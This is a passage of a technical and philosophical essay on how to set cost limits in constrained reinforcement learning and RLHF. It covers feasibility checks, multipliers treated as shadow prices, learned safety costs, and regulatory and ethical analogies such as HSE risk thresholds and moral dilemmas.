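In their mathematics experiment, Girgis and colleagues use a limit for another purpose, to stop the model from shortening its answers at the expense of correctness. They say correctness still matters above the 95% target, so the target does not mean that 5% wrong answers are acceptable.

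### The point where a score stops helping

Moskovitz and colleagues measured where their limits should be. They trained five agents to maximise only the score for wording, called METEOR, and five to maximise only the score for intent, while tracking a separate evaluation score. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell while the training score kept rising. The point at which the evaluation score starts to fall is called the proxy point.

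But the scores are correlated, so training an agent on one also changes the other. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore pooled the data from all ten runs and fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both scores together, leaving out regions with little data. The peak of this surface differed from the pair of separate proxy points, and agents trained towards this peak did better than agents trained towards the separate points. The thresholds were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. Lowering them by 10% made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off at a lower value.

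Fitting the limits jointly gives some protection against infeasibility, because the surface covers only combinations close to ones that agents have produced. The limits could still be infeasible, since they come from the peak of the fitted surface, which no single run had reached. In this case the thresholds turned out to be achievable, because the method that requires both scores to equal their thresholds came close to both. Separate proxy points give less protection, because each comes from agents that were free to ignore the other score.

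Moskovitz and colleagues ran into incompatible thresholds when they automated the search. They used Nelder–Mead, a gradient-free optimisation method, to propose new pairs of thresholds during a single training run. When it started from random pairs, it proposed combinations that the model could not achieve, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. They therefore started the search near the untrained model's scores and limited each pair to an eighth of the training steps. If the model had not reached a pair by then, they evaluated the model as it was and moved on to the next pair. The step limit keeps an infeasible pair from using up the whole run, but it does not distinguish a pair that the model cannot reach from one that it would reach with more training.

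The approach also needs a trustworthy outside evaluation. Moskovitz and colleagues used an average of automatic measures of wording and diversity, which they selected so that turning points would appear, not to represent what people prefer. The experiment shows how to find a turning point once a good evaluation exists, but not that 0.23 and 0.48 are good limits for conversation.

### The zero point of a learned cost

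When people's judgements define the cost, they can also define the limit. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues train the cost model as if each prompt had an imaginary response on the border between safe and harmful, with a score of zero. The model estimates that a response with score C has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−C)) of being more harmful than the borderline one. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of −3 gives about 5%.

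The limit on the average score was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Zero has a clear meaning, but the meaning of −3 can change between rounds, because Dai and colleagues retrained the cost model each round and, from the second round, added a penalty that pulls its scores towards zero. An average of −3 also doesn't imply a 5% rate of harm, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones.

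The zero point of a learned cost can also be in the wrong place. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* tests this on simulated robots, where the true cost is known. It runs methods that learn a cost from people's safety judgements, then measures the true cost of the resulting policies.

| Task | True limit | Trained on true cost | Standard preference model | Judgements of short segments | The paper's method |
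|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 8.2 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 20.1 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 4.3 | 37.5 |

The standard model allows too much cost. According to the paper, this is because the model infers a symmetric distribution of costs, whereas real costs have a long tail of very bad episodes. The method based on short segments overestimates costs, and on Button its agent earned a negative return. Tightening the standard model's limit lowered the true cost, but the paper's own method balanced return and safety better. Outside a simulation, a developer would also not know how much to tighten the limit, because the true limit is only implicit in people's labels.

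Safety labels can protect against joint infeasibility when people judge the same response for every kind of harm. Suppose every prompt has a response, often a refusal, that they label safe on all counts and that the cost models score at or below zero. Always giving that response then meets every cost limit if the limits are set to zero. This protection ends if the developer tightens the limits to −3 or adds a minimum for helpfulness, because a safe label does not establish that a response meets these stricter requirements.

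### Limits that the agent has to estimate

*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) studies an agent that does not know its limits in advance. Its examples are a car in a country with unfamiliar traffic laws and a clinical trial of a new drug. At each step, the agent observes a noisy reading of each limit. It averages the readings from recent episodes so that the estimate can follow changes, and it includes more episodes as training continues so that the estimate can also become more accurate.

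The agent can then be pessimistic, tightening each estimated limit by the possible error, or optimistic, loosening it by the same amount. Zuo and He prove that over T episodes both the lost reward and the total violation grow roughly as the square root of T. Their duality results assume that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its estimated limit.

Estimation can therefore create or hide a conflict. In the two-action example with true limits of 0.6, pessimistic limits conflict whenever the error allowance is above 0.1. By the paper's formula, with 10,000 episodes and 90% confidence, the allowance falls to 0.1 only after about 5,200 readings for each action. With true limits of 0.3, optimistic limits do not conflict while the allowance is at least 0.2. The conflict appears as the estimates improve, so the multipliers could start to climb in a run that had shown no problem.

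The method also does not specify who supplies the readings. A drug trial might provide noisy evidence about the dose at which side effects begin, but a car cannot sample the number of collisions that a country considers acceptable, because somebody has to decide that number before it can be estimated.

### Why a limit of zero is difficult

Zero is the obvious limit for serious harms. Most costs cannot be negative, so an average of zero means the harm almost never happens in any episode, not just that it is rare on average. For this reason, *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero for all ten existing methods in its comparison.

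No policy can have a cost below zero, so none can stay strictly below a limit of zero. The Slater condition therefore fails even if a perfectly safe policy exists. In the two-action example with only the limit d_1 = 0, this does little harm, since any multiplier above 2 makes the agent choose B every time. In tasks with continuous actions, there may be no finite multiplier that works.

Suppose a robot chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, earns a reward of x and incurs a cost of x². With a limit of zero, it must stay still. For a multiplier λ of at least ½, the robot maximises x − λx², so it chooses

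x = 1/(2λ).

This is above zero for every finite λ. The multiplier must be 5 for a limit of 0.01, 50 for a limit of 0.0001, and infinite for a limit of zero. The first small movement adds reward but almost no cost, so ruling it out requires an enormous penalty.

The plain multiplier update is another problem, because it lowers a multiplier only when the cost is below the limit. That cannot happen here, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. If the two-action agent keeps trying A 1% of the time to explore, then with η = 0.1 its multiplier rises by 1 every thousand rounds throughout training. A few accidents early in training also raise the multiplier permanently, even if the agent later becomes perfectly safe.

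When *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* lowered the cost limit from the usual 25 to zero, the Lagrangian methods could no longer earn a reasonable reward, which the paper attributes to unstable training. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) tried a limit of zero on a robot hand and several walking robots. There were very few failures, but performance dropped, so the experiments used a limit of 0.1 instead.

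A small positive limit restores the Slater margin if a policy with zero cost exists. The designer then has to formally accept some harm. If each episode can contain at most one failure, a limit of 0.1 permits a failure in one episode out of ten.

Joint feasibility is simpler to state when every limit is zero. A sum of non-negative costs is zero only if each cost is zero, so several zero limits are equivalent to one zero limit on the total. A designer can test them all by training one agent to minimise the total, and the costs' units do not affect whether the total can reach zero.

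### A feasibility check before training

For other limits, a designer can switch off the reward and look for the policy whose largest violation is as small as possible:

minimise t subject to J_Ci(π) ≤ d_i + t for every i.

This problem always has a solution, because a large enough t satisfies every constraint. If the smallest such value, t*, is negative, the limits are jointly feasible and the Slater margin is −t*. If t* is zero, they are feasible with no margin. If it is positive, no policy meets them all, and t* is how much the designer would have to loosen every limit. In the two-action example, t* is −0.1 when both limits are 0.6, 0 when both are 0.5, and 0.2 when both are 0.3. Changing the units of a cost can change the size of t* but not its sign.

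For a small CMDP written in terms of occupancy measures, this is a linear program that a standard solver can handle exactly. For a neural agent, the designer can give the costs weights that add up to one, train the agent to minimise the weighted sum, and shift weight towards the costs that exceed their limits the most. The weights cannot diverge, even when the limits conflict, because their sum is fixed. The objective also has no reward term for the costs to outweigh.

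The procedure bounds t* from both sides. The largest violation of any one policy the designer has tested is an upper bound. For any choice of weights, the lowest weighted sum of violations that a policy can achieve is a lower bound. With limits of 0.3 and equal weights, every policy has a weighted violation of 0.2, so t* is at least 0.2. The policy p = 0.5 has a largest violation of 0.2, so t* is exactly 0.2. Poorly chosen weights give a weaker lower bound. For example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give a bound of 0, which doesn't show whether the limits can be met.

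For a neural agent, only the upper bound is reliable, because training may not find the true minimum of the weighted sum. Finding a policy that meets every limit is therefore close to proof that the limits are feasible, but failing to find one is only a reason to investigate before starting a full training run.

PPO-SAT, one of the methods Moskovitz and colleagues compared, comes close to this check. It has no separate task reward and trains the model only to bring both scores to their thresholds, by penalising the squared distance from each. However, someone has to choose its fixed weights. It also applies the penalty to each response separately, so a model whose average scores exactly match the thresholds can still have a penalty.

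A check without reward can also succeed by finding a policy that does nothing useful. A robot that stands still may meet every safety limit, just as Roy and colleagues' agent obeyed five rules without reaching its goal. If the designer needs a minimum level of performance, the check should include it as another limit. A policy that passes then shows that the agent can meet the safety limits and still perform well enough, and its measured costs give the designer limits known to be compatible.

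## The value judgment in a cost limit

Limits that are jointly feasible can still be bad. Setting a cost limit, like setting a penalty weight, means deciding how much harm to accept for the sake of reward. With a limit, though, training determines the exchange rate between harm and reward.

### The price inside a limit

Suppose an agent can follow three policies, with average costs and returns of (10, 40), (20, 70) and (40, 100). It can also mix them by picking one at random before each episode. Under an average cost limit of 25, it does best by following the second policy in three quarters of episodes and the third in the rest, for an average return of 77.5. Raising the limit by one unit would let the agent use the third policy more often and add 1.5 to the average return, so the shadow price is 1.5.

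| Cost limit | Best return | Shadow price per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No policy meets the limit | None |
| 15 | 55 | 3 |
| 20 | 70 | Anything from 1.5 to 3 |
| 25 | 77.5 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 |

At the optimum, this price equals the Lagrange multiplier. Boyd and Vandenberghe give a short proof in *Convex Optimization*, a standard textbook. Let V(d) be the best return under the limit d, and λ the optimal multiplier. The Lagrangian is at most V(d) for every policy, so a policy that meets a new limit d + u returns at most V(d) + λu. Loosening the limit therefore raises the best return by at most λ per unit, and tightening it lowers the best return by at least λ per unit. If V has a single slope at d, that slope is λ. At a limit of 20, the slope is 3 just below the limit and 1.5 just above it, and every multiplier between those values is optimal. Ding and colleagues prove the corresponding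 result for CMDPs.

The same inequality shows that the multiplier poorly predicts the effect of large changes in the limit. At 1.5 per unit, tightening the limit from 25 to 15 should reduce the return by 15, but it reduces it by 22.5.

*CLAUSE* (2025) interprets the multipliers as shadow prices in a system that answers questions from a graph of facts, with limits on interaction steps, tokens and the size of the graph it consults. The multiplier on tokens is the accuracy gained by allowing one more token. Few people would object to trading accuracy against tokens, but the same mathematics applies when the cost is the number of injuries.

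A designer who knows the exchange rate between return and harm and keeps the limit at 25 gives up 1.5 units of return to avoid one more unit of harm. With a limit of 15, the designer gives up 3. Someone who values a unit of harm at 2 units of return would find a limit of 25 too loose and a limit of 15 too strict, because return minus twice the cost is highest for the second policy alone, which has a cost of 20.

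The designer may have meant the limit of 25 as a promise, not a trade, and would have kept it whether the multiplier was 1.5 or 15. In that case the multiplier describes the task and not the designer's values. But the people who would have benefited from the extra return still lose it. Refusing to exceed the limit for any amount of extra return is also a value judgment, and a stronger one than accepting a particular exchange rate.

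The argument is stronger when one limit covers several places. For example, two warehouses might have the same three policies, with the second earning twice as much from each. With a limit of 25 in both, the Lagrange multiplier is 1.5 in the first and 3 in the second, and the total return is 232.5. Changing the limits to 20 and 30 leaves the total harm at 50 and raises the total return to 240, but workers in the second warehouse then face 50% more harm than those in the first. Equal limits give everyone the same protection, but a designer generally can't combine them with equal multipliers, which get the most return for a given total harm.

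Research papers usually take the limit as given, which makes the choice of multiplier look technical. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that generates several responses and picks the one with the highest reward minus a multiplier, λ, times cost. In its tests, a multiplier above the calibrated value met the limit but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. That loss is unnecessary only if the limit is right, and someone who thinks the limit is too loose would consider the larger multiplier an improvement.

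### What a limit does better than a weight

The strongest argument for limits is that more people can discuss them. In *Safety as a Budget*, a study of models that read images and text, Han (2026) observes that operators state their requirements as rates, such as helping with at most a few percent of harmful requests. Tuning a weight instead leads to a trade-off "that nobody chose". A parent or regulator can have an opinion about harm in 1% of responses without knowing what a weight of 0.4 would do.

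However, the stated rate may differ from the rate users experience. With a calibrated scorer, limits of 20%, 10% and 5% on harmful help led to rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% on Han's test prompts, which were different from the training prompts. Stricter limits led to lower rates, but the model trained under the 5% limit still exceeded it. People who agree to a 5% limit therefore also need to see the measured rate.

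A limit also protects people when the gains from harming them grow. If all three returns in the example doubled, an agent with a fixed weight of 2 would switch from the second policy to the third, and the cost would rise from 20 to 40. Under a limit of 25, the cost would stay at 25.

Another argument is that safety can be good enough, but that depends on the harm. For example, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes two types of limit on hazardous substances in workplace air. For some substances, the evidence supports a level at which breathing them day after day carries minimal risk, and a committee that reviews the science recommends that level. For others, including many that cause cancer, nobody can identify a safe level, so a second committee recommends what good practice can achieve, after weighing the health risk against the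 cost and effort of reducing exposure.

Going below the first type of limit brings little benefit, but going below the second still prevents illness. Most cost limits in reinforcement learning resemble the second type. With a limit of 25 unsafe contacts, for example, the 24th contact does as much damage as the 26th.

Weights can also be public. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million as the value of preventing one death when it compared the costs and benefits of safety measures. People could dispute this figure because they know what a pound is worth. Reward units in reinforcement learning often have no such familiar value, since a reward may add points for progress to a bonus for success. Part of the case for limits therefore depends on the reward being hard to interpret, and that part is weaker when the reward is money or lives saved.

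The main objection to limits is that the price is unknown until training ends. A committee that agrees on a limit of 25 doesn't know whether it has accepted a price of 1.5 or 15. Setting a relaxation price in advance avoids this problem, but people find that kind of number hard to judge.

Setting a cost limit without knowing how much reward it will sacrifice has one advantage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which draws on limits in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, argues that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they know what it is. Fixing a threshold in advance prevents this, but it also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates of risk.

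A reasonable compromise is to fix the limit first and then publish how much return is lost per unit of tightening, with an agreement about which values would trigger a review. The final multiplier may be a poor estimate of this rate because it can oscillate and normalisation rescales it. It is safer to train under two nearby limits and compare the returns. In the example, limits of 20 and 25 give returns of 70 and 77.5, so tightening the limit lowers the return by 1.5 per unit.

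### Judgments that come before the number

Before choosing d_i, somebody has to decide which events count as a cost, and counting only deaths can miss other public concerns. In 1993 four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in England. The historic risk of death from such activities was low, and regulators normally reserved licensing for much more dangerous ones. Public consultation nevertheless supported licensing the companies that ran them, and the rules came into force in 1996. HSE explains that society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that take young people on such activities.

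The next decision is whose costs to average together. A harm rate of 1% across all users can mean 0% for nine tenths of them and 10% for the rest. In the late 1990s, the annual risk of death from gas in Britain, averaged over the population, was 1 in 1,510,000. But some landlords were skipping simple safety checks, which put their tenants at greater risk. The Health and Safety Executive responded with enforcement and publicity, even though the average risk was already below the level that people often regard as broadly acceptable.

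Constrained training has the same weakness. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee covers an average over prompts, not each prompt or response. They add that setting a minimum for a protected group requires preferences from an identified group and a justified threshold.

Some papers limit the average cost across responses because a limit on every response is computationally hard to enforce. Safe RLHF does this, as does *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025). But a user who gets a harmful response might not accept that very safe responses to other people make up for it.

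Pooling different harms under one limit has a similar effect. US regulators of rocket launches used to apply a separate threshold of 30 in a million to each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single threshold of 100 in a million for the total. A launch with risks of 50, 10 and 10 in a million would fail the old test but pass the new one. Pooling can remove a conflict between limits, but only by allowing one of the harms to grow.

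An expected total can also hide rare disasters. Suppose one policy injures one person in every episode, while another injures 1,000 people in one episode out of 1,000 and nobody in the rest. Both have an average cost of 1. Many regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill several people at once. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, many of them limit the risk to an individual to one in a million per year, but the acceptable frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. The limits cover different industries, but a 100,000-fold range probably reflects different judgments as well.

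A designer can give disasters their own indicator cost and limit. But if the limit is one in a million, the agent may never experience a disaster in training, and confirming that it meets the limit takes millions of test episodes. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) instead constrains the whole distribution by limiting the average shortfall below every level in a range. This replaces the single multiplier with a set of weights over those levels, so the designer has to defend many judgments instead of one.

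Finally, the designer must decide whether separate groups get equal limits, even when they are exposed to the same hazard. As a guideline, HSE treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for most workers, but lowers that threshold to 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them.

### How much evidence is enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments even when they only accept or reject a hypothesis. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so the scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. We need more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

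Setting a cost limit requires a judgment about how much harm is acceptable. Testing whether a finished policy meets the limit requires another, about how much evidence is enough. Chittepu and colleagues tolerate a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model, which reflects a judgment about how serious that mistake would be. A 10% chance might be acceptable for a chatbot that is occasionally rude, but it would be much too high for a machine that delivers drugs to patients.

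The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should supply probabilities and leave decisions to the people who act on them. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) describes Jeffrey's example of a polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor vaccinating a child and a vet vaccinating a monkey face different consequences, so a single verdict on the vaccine cannot suit both. Rudner had already answered a similar objection by arguing that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, which again requires enough evidence.

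Jeffrey's proposal suggests that, in constrained training, engineers could report the achievable costs and returns, such as the three pairs in the example, and leave the choice of limit to others. This would be clearly better than an engineer picking 25 alone.

But the engineers would still have made some of the value judgments. Karaca argues that people who build classifiers must decide how bad each type of error is before the model exists, because training minimises those error costs. Similarly, engineers must define and average the costs before they can plot any curve. They must also choose which limits to train under, since each limit takes another training run.

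Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) dispute Rudner's conclusion in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*. They argue that thresholds based on social values are no less arbitrary than scientific ones, and that science can manage its errors through procedures that are reliable in the long run. If they are right, a tolerated failure rate of 10% might be defensible as a scientific convention, but the cost limit would still be a value judgment because it governs what a machine may do to people. Even Jeffrey left decisions about action to people's values.

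Setting a cost limit also raises the question of who should make the value judgment. HSE's document on nuclear power stations quotes Sir Frank Layfield, who led a public inquiry into a British reactor, as writing that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object that AI companies and safety organisations are setting risk tolerances for military AI in place of democratic processes. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the problem of defining acceptable risk in a way that relates to actual harms is still unsolved.

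Delaying the value judgment does not avoid it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that companies already make it implicitly whenever they decide to develop or release a model. A research team also makes it implicitly when it takes its cost limit from a benchmark.

### Are any limits absolute?

HSE distinguishes equity-based and utility-based approaches to risk. Under the equity approach, everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, so a risk above the limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits. Under the utility approach, a safety measure is worthwhile if its benefits justify its cost. HSE's own framework uses both, ruling out risks above an upper limit and requiring further reductions below it unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Only very low risks, around one death per million people per year, usually need no further action.

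A standard CMDP sets the upper limit on cost but does not penalize cost below it, so an agent gains nothing by reducing its cost from 25 to 20. A designer can get closer to the framework by keeping the limit and subtracting a fixed weight times the cost from the reward. With a limit of 25 and a weight of 2, the agent in the example chooses a cost of 20. If all the returns doubled, the agent would choose a cost of 40 under the weight alone, but the limit would hold it at 25.

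Even HSE's upper limits are not quite absolute, since HSE allows an activity to continue for exceptional reasons. The limits also rarely bind. In 1999/2000 the annual death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work and 1 in 21,438 in construction, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. A limit with that much slack has a shadow price of zero, so we can infer little from its survival about how much benefit people would give up to keep it.

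Absolute limits appeal most when one group bears the harm and another gets the benefit. They stop benefits to the second group from justifying harm to the first beyond the limit, whereas a penalty allows more harm whenever the benefit is large enough. But nearly every activity carries some risk of serious harm, so banning all risk would forbid almost everything. The designer has to choose an acceptable probability instead, and that threshold permits a risk just below it even for a small benefit and forbids a risk just above it even for an enormous one.

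Absolute limits can also conflict, leaving no permitted action. A designer who sets more than one absolute limit assumes that they are jointly feasible, and it is better to check this before committing to them.

### Conflicting limits and moral dilemmas

In a moral dilemma, a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a student in wartime France must choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who depends on him.

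Jointly infeasible limits put a designer in a similar position. For example, an ambulance service might have one vehicle for two districts that often call at the same moment, and it might have promised that neither district will wait in more than 30% of these cases. This is the two-action example with both limits at 0.3. Whatever the dispatcher does, at least one district waits more often than promised.

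Many philosophers think that a duty still holds when someone has to break it, and that the person may still owe an apology or compensation. Similarly, a ranking or a penalty for relaxing the limits can determine which district waits for an ambulance, but the service still owes that district an explanation. If nobody makes the choice deliberately, units and step sizes determine who waits, and that is an embarrassing explanation to give.

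The comparison fails if one of the limits is a mistake, because both duties in a real dilemma must be genuine. Ding and colleagues treat their limits as provisional because a limit may be wrong. If the ambulance service copied its 30% from another city's contract, the conflict is good evidence that the figure was wrong, and changing it to 50% may break no duty. But if each district closed its own ambulance station because it relied on the promise, changing the number does not cancel the obligation. The costs, limits and multipliers are the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell them apart from the training log.

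Some philosophers deny that moral dilemmas exist because they think nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. On their view, any infeasible set of limits contains at least one mistake. But this doesn't determine which limit to change, and people protected by different limits will probably disagree about it.

Violations of cost limits also come in degrees, so the service can divide the waiting in any proportion, whereas Sartre's student has to choose one life or the other. And the designer has options that the agent lacks. The dispatcher has to send the ambulance somewhere tonight, but the service can buy a second one. A conflict between limits is most like a true dilemma when both limits reflect real duties and there is no time to change anything else.

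Measurement error can also make limits appear to conflict when they don't. Han set limits of 10% on harmful help and 10% on refusals of legitimate requests. On a sample of responses to legitimate requests, the scoring model gave an average refusal probability of 18%, although the labelled rate was 2%. With a bias of 16 percentage points, the true refusal rate would have to be −6% to meet the limit. The refusal multiplier kept rising and discouraged the trained model from refusing, which worked against the limit on harm. The trained model gave harmful help on 7.6% of test prompts, compared with 8.9% after ordinary training without limits.

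Han corrected the scores with a few hundred labelled responses and left both limits unchanged. The refusal multiplier then stayed near zero, and the model met both limits: harmful help fell to 4.8%, and it refused 4% of legitimate test requests. Someone watching the run before this correction might have concluded that safety and helpfulness were in conflict, and asked which to compromise.
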